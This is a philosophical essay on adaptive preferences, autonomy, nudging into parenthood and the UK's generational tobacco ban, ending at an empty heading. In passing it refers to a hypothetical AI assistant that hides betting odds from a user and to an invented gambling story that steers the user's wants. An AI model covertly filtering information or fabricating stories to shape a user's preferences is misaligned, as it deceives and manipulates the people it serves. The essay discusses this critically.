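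Learning can change preferences too, and Elster uses an example about farm labourers to distinguish it from merely getting used to one's circumstances. Amartya Sen had observed that a labourer who is reluctant to leave the countryside for better-paid work in the city may not dislike the city forever. Suppose the labourer moves and comes to prefer city life. Going back to the farm will restore the old preference if the labourer had merely got used to the city, but will not by itself restore it if the labourer had learned what the city offers. This test is imperfect, because addictions can be irreversible too. The difference matters for policy. A planner has good reason to give extra weight to the preferences of people who have tried both lives, but if people simply come to prefer wherever they are, the planner cannot use their preferences to decide where they should live.

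Character planning is harder to separate from adaptation. Stoics and Buddhists recommend this kind of planning, in which people notice that they are frustrated, understand why, and deliberately change their wants. Elster imagines a man in an imperfect marriage. He might dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down, as the fox would, or learn to appreciate his wife's good points. Elster thinks the second response can make him happier without making him less autonomous, because he acts on a desire about his own desires, whereas a drive pushes the fox. Yet both processes can leave a person content with the same things, and in general only how the want formed distinguishes them.

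Since that history is rarely available, Elster tentatively proposes a test that uses only a person's rankings. Write $x \succ_1 y$ if the person prefers x to y when one set of options is available, and $x \succ_2 y$ if they prefer x to y when another set is. Autonomous preferences should never include a pair for which

$$x \succ_1 y \quad \text{and} \quad y \succ_2 x.$$

Losing an option may turn a preference into indifference, since there is little point in making fine distinctions among things one cannot have, but it should not reverse the preference. A fox that prefers raspberries to strawberries should not start preferring strawberries when it gives up on grapes. In Elster's grimmer example, a free civilian would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, the same person most wants to be a guard and ranks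 being a prisoner last, which violates this condition. A prisoner who became indifferent between freedom and imprisonment but still preferred both to being a guard would satisfy it, and Elster would credit that prisoner with Stoic self-mastery.

The test requires an earlier ranking for comparison, so it is less useful when a preference was prevented from forming. Someone who grew up with few options may never have ranked the ones they lacked.

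Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation by other people. He quotes Lukes on the power to shape what others want, but doubts that rulers can usually do this on purpose. Contented subjects are convenient for rulers, but on Elster's account the subjects adapt because their own frustration would be unbearable. If he is right, people who restrict others' options, perhaps for money or out of habit, can prevent a want from forming without intending to. This may reduce their blame, but they still benefit from the lack of complaints.

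Some people instead want a thing because it is forbidden, which Elster calls counteradaptive preference formation. A parent who bans a video game may make a child want it more than the child otherwise would have. Removing an option to prevent a want therefore risks strengthening it.

### When better options bring more frustration

If adaptation spares people frustration, undoing it can make them feel worse. Elster cites a finding from *The American Soldier*, a study of the US armed forces in the 1940s, that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Good prospects may have led them to expect too much, or promotion may have been common enough for them to stop suppressing the wish for it. The finding alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

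Elster's larger example is the Industrial Revolution, which he supposes raised British workers' wants faster than their ability to satisfy them. The numbers below are invented, but they fit his assumptions about total satisfaction.

| Whose wants do the counting | Pre-industrial life | Early industrial life | Industrial life with more widely shared benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before industrialisation | 10 | 8 | 7 |
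| The same people afterwards | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Before industrialisation, people have the life they most want and score 10 for satisfaction. Afterwards they score 6, because they now want the third life and cannot have it. They wouldn't go back, since the old life would now give them only 3. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must conclude that industrialisation was a mistake, because 6 is less than 10. A utilitarian who looks only at how people rank the lives can't recommend either one, since people prefer the old life before the change and the new life after it.

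Elster thinks the first answer is wrong and the second is no help. He thinks the workers' new wants were more their own than the old ones, and that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. He doesn't claim that frustration is good in itself, or that people should chase material goods forever, a pursuit he thinks eventually becomes an addiction.

If this is right, it counts against antifrustrationism, which favours leaving people's wants dormant whenever arousing them would bring more frustration. But the argument assumes that the new wants were more autonomous. Elster says that only the "falsely sophisticated" would deny this about early industrialisation. He dismisses the doubt too quickly, because life in a factory town also shapes people's wants, and he admits that he cannot give a criterion for an autonomous want.

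### Colburn on hidden explanations

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) agrees that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why, and he tries to supply the explanation. In a later book, Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains after setting aside desires produced by suspect mechanisms. This is circular, because one needs an idea of autonomy to know which mechanisms are suspect.

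Colburn also rejects three ways in which Elster separates adaptation from character planning. The first is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but so is planning, since planners are subject to the laws of nature too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the onset of hunger, which no one thinks threatens a person's autonomy. The third is that planners act on desires about their desires. Colburn responds with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife whose upbringing has taught her to want only obedient desires suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. By this criterion she is planning her character, yet her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers little to independent women.

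Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Deciding for oneself requires that a person would endorse their values if they reflected on them, and that this reflection would be independent. Covert influence destroys that independence. Colburn calls an influence covert if it can explain a person's preference only as long as the person doesn't know that it does.

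He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. Viewers come out wanting ice cream and suppose that they want it for its taste. If they learned about the frames, they might still want some, but they would need another reason or would regard the want as an unwelcome craving. The frames could no longer fully explain a sincere preference. Similarly, the fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that its only reason for believing so is that it cannot reach them. Character planning does not have this problem, because planners know what they are doing and why.

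Colburn's test clearly improves on Elster, but it covers only some cases of prevention. Suppose the user from the betting example learns that the assistant has kept odds and tipsters out of sight all spring. The user can accept that explanation and still not want to bet. The filter was hidden, but it didn't need to be hidden to work, so it isn't covert in Colburn's sense and the test misses it. The test does catch an invented story about a friend ruined by gambling, because the story stops working once the user knows it is invented.

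Colburn's endorsement condition may cover some omissions. He describes a talented geneticist and pianist who devotes herself to curing cancer without ever weighing the two careers against each other. Her choice still counts as an implicit endorsement, partly because she knew what else she could have done. Someone who prevents a want by withholding information keeps the other person from having that knowledge. Colburn also presents the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition for independence, so he could allow that other kinds of influence undermine it too.

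### Jayamma

*Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) describes the best-known human case, a woman named Jayamma who worked at a brick kiln in Kerala, India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings largely on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. Jayamma didn't protest any of this. She took it to be the way things were and saw no use in getting upset about what she couldn't change.

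The fox decides that the grapes are bad, but there is no sign that Jayamma thought equal wages weren't worth having. She could also have accurately explained her acceptance by saying that complaining would achieve nothing. Her acceptance didn't depend on that explanation being hidden from her, so Colburn's test gives no reason to think it was covertly caused. Something other than deception may still have been wrong with how her preferences formed.

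Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes several changes that writers often treat as one. In resignation, people keep a want but stop acting on it because they have learned that acting is useless or that their wishes don't matter. In what Breakey calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, they stop having the want because it was making them unhappy. In sour grapes proper, they form a false belief that the thing they wanted isn't desirable.

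If Jayamma was resigned, she still wanted better pay, so nobody had prevented that want from forming. The kiln frustrated it every payday. The philosopher Harriet Baber defends a similar view, which *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* describes as an account of constrained rational choice. On this view, poor women make the best of bad options, and their choices don't show that they like those options. If the kiln had offered Jayamma a man's wage, she would presumably have taken it, which would fit Baber's view.

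But this covers only the money. Nussbaum argues that Jayamma also seemed to lack a sense that anyone was wronging her. She may have wanted more rupees without wanting to be treated as an equal, since wanting equal treatment requires thinking of oneself as entitled to it. Probably, then, the kiln overrode her want for money, and her circumstances kept a want for equal standing from forming.

### Two separate wrongs

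Even if someone's preference formed badly, it does not follow that others may disregard it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. She enjoys the competition and knows that she plays well. Banning her from tennis would harm her and would not undo what her parents did.

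Preventing a preference from forming and overriding one already held are two possible wrongs. Different people can commit them, and neither excuses the other. Amy's parents arranged her childhood so that she could not develop other interests. Anyone who now took away her racket would be overriding a preference she holds.

Many remedies avoid the wrong of overriding a preference. Raising Jayamma's wage would not override one, because she never preferred the lower wage and had only stopped objecting to it. Opening the better jobs to women would still let her stay in her current job. Conflicts arise when a person has come to value the arrangement itself, as Friedman's obedient wife does, or when a reformer proposes to close an option. If a campaigner had the kiln shut down for exploiting women, Jayamma would lose a job she wanted to keep, for the sake of equality she had not asked for.

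### How far suspicion of a preference should go

Nussbaum and Sen argue that adapted preferences are poor evidence of how well someone is doing. Sen has often cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows. This does not establish that the widows were so much healthier, because people who have learned to expect little may not notice a deprivation or may not report it.

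This view gives a ready reason to condemn preventing a preference from forming, since it measures the loss by what people are able to do and be, whatever they want. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves, and she accepts that the list goes against those preferences. The override is limited because the political goal is capability, not functioning. The state should make sure that Jayamma can get an education or a promotion, but she may decline both. A government acting on this view would override her preferences about which opportunities society provides, if she had any, but not her choices among them. Nussbaum concedes that even this relies on an ideal of critical choice that doesn't match how many people live.

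Adaptation plays a surprisingly small part in this argument. As Breakey notes, Nussbaum accepts that people who once wished as children that they could fly have adapted their preferences and are better off for it. Jayamma's case differs because equal treatment is an important human good and flying is not. Dorsey (2018) generalises the point in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, the reason cannot be that they are adaptive. A critic has to name some other fault, such as harm or injustice. Dorsey's argument neither condemns prevention nor permits overriding, but it does imply that a common excuse for overriding, "you only want that because you had no choice", is insufficient.

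*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies that some adaptations are faulty in themselves because they involve an error in reasoning. If a driver ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior because of a long daily commute, and the efficient car turns out to be unavailable, the driver can sensibly settle for the elegant one. But the driver has no reason to believe that efficiency matters less, since the commute is just as long. This error explains what is wrong with the fox better than the mere fact that he adapted. It doesn't help much with prevention, because someone who never formed the first ranking hasn't revised it for a bad reason. Jayamma doesn't seem to have made this error either, since she apparently settled for her job without changing her mind about what would be better.

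Serene Khader, who has written about adaptive preferences in development work, considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up in better ones. Someone with such a preference may still be able to think for themselves. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* reports Khader's warning against assuming that oppressed women feel inferior, since they often show a clear sense of their own worth when they compare themselves with their peers.

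Khader has also described women who still prefer a subordinate role after receiving small loans meant to empower them. Khader calls this the "self-subordination social recognition paradox". A woman may gain respect from the people around her by accepting a role that holds her back. An aid worker who overrode that preference could deprive her of that respect without giving her anything to replace it. On Khader's account, conditions that keep people from wanting a decent life are therefore wrong, but suspicion about an existing preference is a reason to talk to the person. The account would more easily justify changing her opportunities with her participation than deciding for her.

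Donald Bruckner, a philosopher who defends many adaptive preferences, is more permissive still. According to Breakey, Bruckner counts such a preference as rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. The person must be able to keep the preference autonomously, but it doesn't matter how they acquired it. Amy easily meets this standard, as does someone who gives up a hopeless ambition and is glad to have done so.

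Respecting preferences that people endorse on reflection is an attractive rule against overriding, because it leaves the verdict to the person whose life it is. But it gives almost no guidance about prevention, because it applies only to preferences that already exist. The people most likely to endorse a narrow set of preferences include those whose upbringing kept other standards from forming. Friedman's obedient wife might endorse her obedience after long reflection. Bruckner could reply that an outsider who discounts her answer is replacing her standard with their own. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to override her preference, but not to someone who objects to how she was brought up.

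Rosa Terlazzo's account fits both judgements best. On her view, the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for them from another, because experiences can change what people care about so deeply that an adapted preference comes to match what is good for them. When Jayamma was a girl, she could still have grown up expecting equal treatment, and growing into someone who didn't expect it was probably worse for her. But for a woman of fifty who has built her life around her household role and values it, fulfilling the preferences she has may well be better than receiving what she would have wanted had she grown up differently. So it can be wrong to prevent a want from forming and also wrong to later override the preference that took its place.

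A drawback of Terlazzo's view is that it favors whoever prevented the want. If they keep it from forming for long enough, the person's good changes to fit the result, and interfering becomes harder to justify. The view does not make the original act any better, and it leaves room for compensation and for treating the next generation differently. But it implies that the case for intervening is strongest early on, when the person concerned can say the least about it. Like the choice-relative view of the pill cases, it also has the problem that there may be no single answer to how good a preference is for someone.

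### Freedom and eliminated desires

All of these accounts concern whether the preference is good for the person or really theirs. Another objection to prevention is about freedom and applies even if the person is perfectly happy. Isaiah Berlin objected to defining freedom as being able to do what one wants. On that definition, as Elster quotes him, "I could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them", and a jailer could free prisoners by conditioning them to enjoy their cells. Berlin thought this absurd and concluded that freedom depends largely on which options are open to people, including options they don't currently want.

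Elster replies that Berlin's argument doesn't distinguish between different ways of losing a desire. Neither conditioning by somebody else nor unconscious adaptation makes a person free. But Elster thinks someone who deliberately learns to want only what they can have is free in a sense the Stoics would recognise. He proposes that, other things being equal, a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things they want to do and are free to do or not do. The freedom not to do them ensures that the wants didn't arise from a lack of alternatives.

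The two measures disagree about prevention. Take a promotion at the kiln, and ask whether it adds to a woman's freedom.

| Her situation | Unmet want | Adds to freedom if open options count | Adds to freedom on Elster's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the promotion and can have it | No | Yes | Yes |
| She wants it but the kiln refuses | Yes | No | No |
| Someone kept her from wanting it, but she could have it | No | Yes | No |
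| Someone kept her from wanting it, and she couldn't have it | No | No | No |

Counting open options explains what is wrong in the last row, which is close to Jayamma's situation and the fox's. The kiln takes away as much freedom from a woman who doesn't want the promotion as from one who does. But by the same measure, nothing is lost in the third row, where someone has prevented the want and left the job open. The same is true for the user whose assistant hides the betting odds, since the user can still go to the betting sites.

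Under Elster's definition, the third row involves as great a loss of freedom as an outright refusal. This seems too broad, since a librarian who never mentions chess to a reader would also reduce the reader's freedom if the reader would have taken it up. Elster's point about the second and fourth rows is more persuasive. If a person has many wants they aren't free to act on, that is some evidence that a lack of options hasn't shaped their wants in general. The woman whom the kiln refuses at least wants something it doesn't offer her, but her contented colleague's wants don't show whether a lack of options shaped them.

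The political philosopher Philip Pettit extends Berlin's argument. Berlin showed that people can't become free by ceasing to want the options they are denied. Pettit considers someone who has every option open, but only because a powerful master is in a good mood. If open options were enough for freedom, a person could become free by keeping such a master friendly with flattery. Pettit finds this as absurd as becoming free by learning to love prison. He concludes that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to close their options, and he calls subjection to such power domination.

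Pettit's argument about power over options extends fairly naturally to power over wants. Suppose the foreman at the kiln could keep the women there from ever hearing that other kilns pay equally, and nobody could stop him. Even if he tells them everything, they depend on his willingness to keep doing so. On this view, the important question in the third row is whether the woman, or somebody answerable to her, can restrain the person who shapes what she comes to want. A friend who steers the conversation away from gambling usually has no such power, because other friends will mention gambling. Someone who controls most of what a person hears may have that power even if they never misuse it.

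## Being nudged into parenthood

Jayamma's wants adapted over many years to the options she had. A single decision can also change what a person wants, and philosophers' usual example is having a first child. Nudging someone into parenthood may create the preferences that later lead them to approve of the nudge. Those preferences may never form if the person is nudged away from having children.

### Decisions that change the person who makes them

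In *Becoming a Vampire*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all accepted, and they say that life now has a meaning it never had before, but that no human could understand why. The person can't know what they would be choosing, or what they would miss by refusing.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting durian for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences or their sense of who they are, which tasting a new fruit rarely does. Paul considers having a first child transformative in both ways. A parent's attachment depends on the particular child, so nobody can know what it will be like before that child arrives, and becoming a parent often changes what someone cares about most.

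Under standard decision theory, people should estimate how good each outcome would be, multiply by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Epistemic transformation makes it hard to estimate how good parenthood would be. Personal transformation raises a different difficulty, because even someone who knew exactly what parenthood was like would have to decide whether to judge it by their present values or by the values they would have as a parent.

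Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, thinks that Paul exaggerates the epistemic difficulty, because people can ask parents who resemble them and have had related experiences, such as belonging to a family. They know at least that having a child is better than being boiled in oil, so they can give it a rough value. Chang adds that the decision to have a child is mostly about whether to bring someone into one's life, and only partly about which experiences to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul replies that a person who relies on other people's valuations isn't choosing authentically. The debate about nudging doesn't depend on who is right, because it is mainly about personal transformation.

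Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1985) had already described such choices as decisions that transform a person's beliefs and values, that the person cannot undo, and that the person knows to be transformative and irreversible. The rejected option also keeps a "shadow presence", because people go on measuring their lives against it. People who don't realise they are making such a decision are drifting rather than opting. Many nudges work best when nobody notices them, so a nudge could turn what would have been a conscious decision about parenthood into drift.

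Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become the "boring type" his friends had become. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. It is hard to say whether he chose rightly, because he disapproved of that kind of person before he had the child and approved afterward. Ullmann-Margalit also notes that institutions could use incentives to steer such decisions, for example by encouraging law graduates to choose legal aid over corporate work.

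### Approval after the fact

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging in 2008, proposed the "as judged by themselves" test to tell when a nudge helps someone. Under this test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would afterwards judge that it had made them better off. The nudger doesn't have to ask them, but works out what they would say if they had plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no biases. A cafeteria that lists healthy dishes first would pass for customers who want to be healthy but tend to give in to chocolate.

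Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a case called Happy Parent that seems to be a counterexample to the test. The narrator has no children and prefers it that way, because it leaves more time for friends and volunteering and more money for causes that matter to them. But they have talked to enough parents to know that adopting a child would probably reverse this preference. Suppose the government nudges them to adopt. They bond with the child, now prefer their life as a parent, and are glad they were nudged. The nudge therefore passes the test, even though the government steered them towards something they didn't want and changed their ends. Pettigrew considers only what is good for the parent. A government that acted for the sake of children who need homes would not be acting paternalistically, and would need a different justification.

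In 2019, L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself raised the objection that a nudge can pass the test by creating the values by which people approve of it. In a later version, *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), they say that the test is indeterminate for life-changing choices because people might be happy either way. They suggest that facts about welfare may settle which option is better, but acknowledge serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

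The objection doesn't depend on the nudge being gentle. Open for Debate's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021) points out that a government could use subliminal messages or emotional blackmail for months, and the new parent might still be glad that it did. One reply is to ask people whether they are glad they were nudged, not just whether they are glad of the outcome. This protects people who want to make their own decisions, even bad ones. It probably protects new parents less well, because without the nudge they would not have this child, and few could sincerely wish for that. The same difficulty affects both appeals to later approval in tobacco policy and AI objectives that rank outcomes by a user's final preferences.

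### Asking before and after

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has examined the same pattern in people's reasoning about their own choices. On a cold night, someone comfortable on the sofa may go for a run because they will be glad they did. Pettigrew adapts one of Harman's examples to show that such reasoning can go badly wrong, even though it seems sensible here.

Deborah has decided to have a baby and must choose between trying now and waiting three months. She has a virus, and any child she conceives while carrying it will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting would avoid this risk, and she would much rather have a healthy child. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she would not swap them for anybody else, including the healthy child she would have had later. She will then be glad she didn't wait, but this is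 clearly a bad reason not to wait, because she will be glad only because she loves her child, and she would also love a child she conceived later.

An obvious fix is to require that the person would approve of the nudge both before and after it. Deborah would refuse a nudge to conceive now, and the narrator of Happy Parent would refuse a nudge to adopt, so neither nudge would meet this requirement. The nudger would not need to reveal the nudge in advance, because the approval is still hypothetical.

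Pettigrew rejects this repair because of another case, Unhappy Parent. The narrator slightly prefers parenthood and values both lives highly. If they stay child-free, they will keep these values and feel mild regret. If they adopt, they will come to think poorly of their life as a parent, and even more poorly of the child-free life. They prefer parenthood both before and after adopting, so the repair permits a nudge to adopt. Yet the nudge leads them into a life they will hardly value, when they could have had one they valued a great deal.

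Both tests depend only on which life a person ranks higher. In Unhappy Parent, the value of both lives falls sharply, but the ranking stays the same.

### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew therefore takes into account how much a person values each life. On his view, someone who makes a decision is acting for all the selves who make up their life, rather as a government acts for citizens who disagree. With one present self and one later self, the value of an outcome is

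$$V = w_{\text{now}}\,u_{\text{now}} + w_{\text{later}}\,u_{\text{later}}, \qquad w_{\text{now}} + w_{\text{later}} = 1.$$

Here $u_{\text{now}}$ is the value the present self places on that whole life, and $u_{\text{later}}$ is the value placed on it by the later self who would live it. The weights $w$ are how much each self counts. A nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted values favour it both before and after it happens.

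Suppose a person now scores parenthood 6 and a child-free life 10. Later, they would score their life 12 if they had become a parent, or 9 if they had remained child-free.

| Life | Present self | Later self living that life | Equal weights | Three quarters on the later self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthood | 6 | 12 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Child-free | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.25 |

With equal weights, staying child-free wins by half a point. If the later self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood wins. The result changes when the later self's weight passes four sevenths, or about 57%.

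The method handles Unhappy Parent well. In Pettigrew's version, the present self scores parenthood 128 and a child-free life 120. The later self would score parenthood 12 if they had become a parent, but would still score a child-free life 120 if they had not. Even with three quarters of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores 99, below the 120 for a child-free life. The method also seems to work for Deborah. She would presumably love either child equally, so the later scores roughly cancel out and her present preference for waiting determines the result.

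Happy Parent is a more awkward case. Pettigrew has the present self score parenthood 8 and a child-free life 12, while the later self would score parenthood 128. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 38 overall and a child-free life 12. The nudge therefore passes the weighted test, although it seemed plainly illegitimate at the start. On these numbers, it would pass if the later self had any weight above one thirtieth. Pettigrew accepts that governments may sometimes nudge people into transformative experiences, but thinks they will rarely know enough to do so. Much of the original worry remains, because a nudger who wants to pass the test should steer people towards whatever they will become most intensely attached to, and strong attachments are what made later approval look like poor evidence.

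The sums also require the two selves to score their lives on the same scale. Parents may simply use higher numbers. If a parent's 12 equalled only 10 on their earlier scale, parenthood would score 9 in the last column, less than the alternative's 9.25. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but Paul doubts that meaningful comparisons are possible. She also objects that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

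### Who sets the weights

On Pettigrew's account, the person making the decision sets the weights, within limits. They must give every self some weight, unless they find that self's values morally abhorrent. They may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self whom the decision will affect especially strongly. Otherwise they are free to favour their present self, and many people give less weight to a future self they don't recognise themselves in. In the example above, someone who puts three quarters of the weight on their present self scores parenthood 7.5 and a child-free life 9.75.

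A government that wants to nudge people has to find out what weights they use. It could look at what they say about their future selves, at their past choices, and at how similar people behave. Ordinary nudges raise the same issue. Suppose someone nudges an employee to raise their monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether that serves the employee's ends depends on how much their retired self counts.

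Many people have never set such weights. Pettigrew would allow a nudge if there is strong evidence that the person, had they thought about it, would have chosen weights that favour it. He rejects nudges that reflect only the government's own choice. He objects to the nudger's power, because a government that shapes its citizens' ends is overreaching, much as it would be if it put party propaganda in schools. His objection can't be that such nudges violate autonomy, at least if autonomy means endorsing one's ends on reflection, since the happy parent does endorse them.

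This seems right, but it makes the exception for unset weights look risky. The evidence about what people would choose is likely to be statistical, and the government gathers and interprets it. A government worried about a falling birth rate has a motive to conclude that people would give their later selves a lot of weight.

### Nudging someone away from parenthood

Suppose the narrator still prefers to stay child-free, but would have drifted into adopting because their partner was keen and their friends all had children. An official arranges the council's website so that adoption appears at the bottom of a long list of ways to help children. The couple sponsor a youth club instead and never discuss adoption again, so the narrator never becomes the devoted parent who would have objected.

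Nudging the narrator into adoption is similar in one respect, since it prevents an older, contented, child-free person who would have objected to the nudge from ever existing. But the narrator already shares that person's preference for a child-free life, whereas nobody ever holds the view of the parent who never existed.

The tests give different results in this case. The table is based on the scores from the earlier example and on the assumptions that people end up preferring whichever life they have and that the weights don't change.

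| Test | Nudge towards parenthood | Nudge away from parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Passes |
| Approval before and afterwards | Fails | Passes |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Fails | Passes |
| Weighted sum, three quarters on the later self | Passes | Fails |

Judging nudges by whether people approve afterwards treats nudges toward parenthood and nudges away from it alike, but only because it permits both. Paul and Sunstein describe this indeterminacy, which in practice leaves the decision to the official.

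Also requiring approval beforehand favours whatever the person wants now. If the narrator had started out wanting a child, the nudge towards adoption would pass and the nudge away from it would fail. So this version protects existing preferences well against being overridden, but it doesn't protect a preference that has yet to form, however much the person would have come to value what it led to.

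The weighted sum is the fairest of the three, because the parent's score of 12 counts even if nobody becomes that parent. If the weights are fixed and the scores don't tie, a nudge in one direction passes exactly when a nudge in the other fails. But the weights may change, because years later a child-free person may find the parent they could have been too alien to deserve much weight, and Pettigrew allows them to discount that self for this reason. Someone who did become a parent is much less likely to discount their parent self. So after the nudge, the weighted sum will tend to favour the life the nudge brought about.

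On Ullmann-Margalit's account, people who consciously decide against having children remain aware of the option they rejected and may come to regret their decision. The couple who never noticed the website's design have no rejected option to look back on, so their lack of regret is weaker evidence that things went well than the contentment of people who considered parenthood and decided against it.

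### When the choice does the transforming

Chang argues that people can transform themselves by the way they choose, as well as through life with a child. Sometimes two options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't make it better than the other. If parenthood and a child-free life were exactly equal for someone, the offer of a part-time nanny would make parenthood better. For many people it wouldn't, and they would also think it odd to decide by tossing a coin.

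Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them, for example to forming a bond with a child. The commitment gives them a new reason to have a child, and so changes who they are before any child arrives. People can't always create reasons this way. If having a child would make someone suicidal, no act of will could make it the right choice. People who don't commit may drift instead, by following their friends or taking the easiest path. They can still end up transformed, but they don't bring about the transformation themselves.

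This suggests an objection to nudging that doesn't depend on anyone's later approval. A nudge makes one path easier, so it encourages people to drift just when they could have committed themselves. The objection applies equally in both directions. The couple who sponsored the youth club lost an opportunity to commit to a child-free life as well as one to commit to parenthood. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi defends a related "moral duty not to interfere with the autonomous self-making of others", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

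The objection relies on the controversial idea that willing something can create a reason to do it, and it matters less when one option is clearly better. A nudge also doesn't stop anyone from committing to an option. Someone might come across adoption because it was first on a list, think about it for a year, and then choose it wholeheartedly. The objection is strongest when the nudge replaces the thinking, as the website's design did for the couple.

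### Nudging only towards settled preferences

Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, defend some nudges even though nudges can change what people appear to prefer. They reject approval after the fact as a justification because it would allow nudges where nobody has shown a bias to correct. For example, some researchers recommend smaller plates in cafeterias to correct a visual illusion about portion size, and report that customers are no less satisfied. But people also take plate size as a sign of how much it is normal to eat, so smaller plates may introduce a new bias.

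Fabian and Dold would allow a nudge only if it is established beforehand that the person has an "agentic" preference and that a bias is getting in its way. Agentic preferences develop through repeated cycles in which people try something, notice how it feels and how others respond, and adjust. They tend to be stable, to fit with the person's wider goals, and to bring few surprises when satisfied. A taste in music often qualifies, but a school-leaver's choice of degree usually doesn't, because school-leavers have had little chance to try the alternatives.

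A preference about having a first child looks much more like the choice of degree, because people can't try parenthood several times and adjust, and it tends to surprise them. So this defence would rarely support a nudge into parenthood, however glad people were afterwards. But someone who has lived without children for twenty years has had plenty of feedback on that life, and may have an agentic preference for keeping it. If relatives were about to pressure them into adopting, a nudge away from parenthood might meet both conditions. The same standard could never support a nudge towards a preference that only parenthood would create. This caution is reasonable for governments, but it favours the life a person has already tried.

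Fabian and Dold also suggest asking people for consent before nudging them. A couple who have decided to adopt but keep missing the agency's deadlines could ask for reminders. Their wish for a child may be as untested as anyone's, so their consent does more to justify the reminders than any evidence that their preference is settled.

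## The UK law that stops the next generation from buying tobacco

The UK's *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* is openly meant to keep millions of people from ever taking up tobacco. From 1 January 2027, it will be an offence to sell tobacco, cigarette papers or herbal smoking products to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. An adult who buys any of these for such a person will also commit an offence. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's announcement, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026).

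Existing adult smokers can keep buying tobacco. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024), a guide updated in November 2026, explains that shops may still sell cigarettes to anyone born before 2009, and vapes to any adult. The Act punishes sellers and go-betweens. Buying, possessing and smoking tobacco will not be crimes, as the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) points out. The minimum age for buying tobacco is currently 18, and the oldest people covered by the ban turn 18 on the day it begins, so nobody who can already buy cigarettes legally will lose the ability to do so.

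New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022, with the same birth date cutoff, but a new government repealed it in early 2024, before the sales ban began. The Maldives has had a generational ban since 1 November 2025. It covers people born on or after 1 January 2007 and, unlike the UK law, forbids them to smoke tobacco as well as to buy it. There is therefore little evidence yet of the effects of such laws over decades.

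### The expected effect

About 4.9 million UK adults, or 9.8%, smoked cigarettes in 2025, down from 20.2% in 2011, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK*. Among people aged 18 to 24, the proportion fell from 25.7% to 7.2%. According to the NHS, smoking-related illness kills around 75,000 people a year.

According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill Impact assessment* (2024), 66% of smokers start before the age of 18 and 83% before the age of 20. People who start before 18 tend to be more dependent on nicotine than those who start after 21, and less likely to quit. Three-quarters of smokers would never have started if they had the choice again. The department's long-term aim is to reduce smoking to 0%.

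Bauld, in *Tobacco and Vapes Bill*, summarises the government's forecast. Under existing policies, smoking among people aged 14 and over would fall from 12.4% in 2023 to 4.9% in 2100. With the new law, it would fall to 1.5% by 2056 and effectively to zero by 2100. ASH's *New year, new smokefree future* reports an estimate that the law would prevent 154,800 deaths by 2100. The modelling covers England, where ASH puts smoking deaths at around 60,000 a year, so this is about as many deaths as smoking now causes there in two and a half years. The number is fairly low partly because smoking usually kills people decades after they start, and partly because fewer young people would smoke even without the law.

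These forecasts depend mostly on how many people the law will stop from starting, which officials estimated from expert opinion. They could hardly have found direct evidence, because no country had tried the policy. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the government's impact assessments, judged the first version of this one not fit for purpose, partly because of the evidence behind its main assumptions (RPC, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill*, 2024). It gave the later version a green rating.

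### One law that does both

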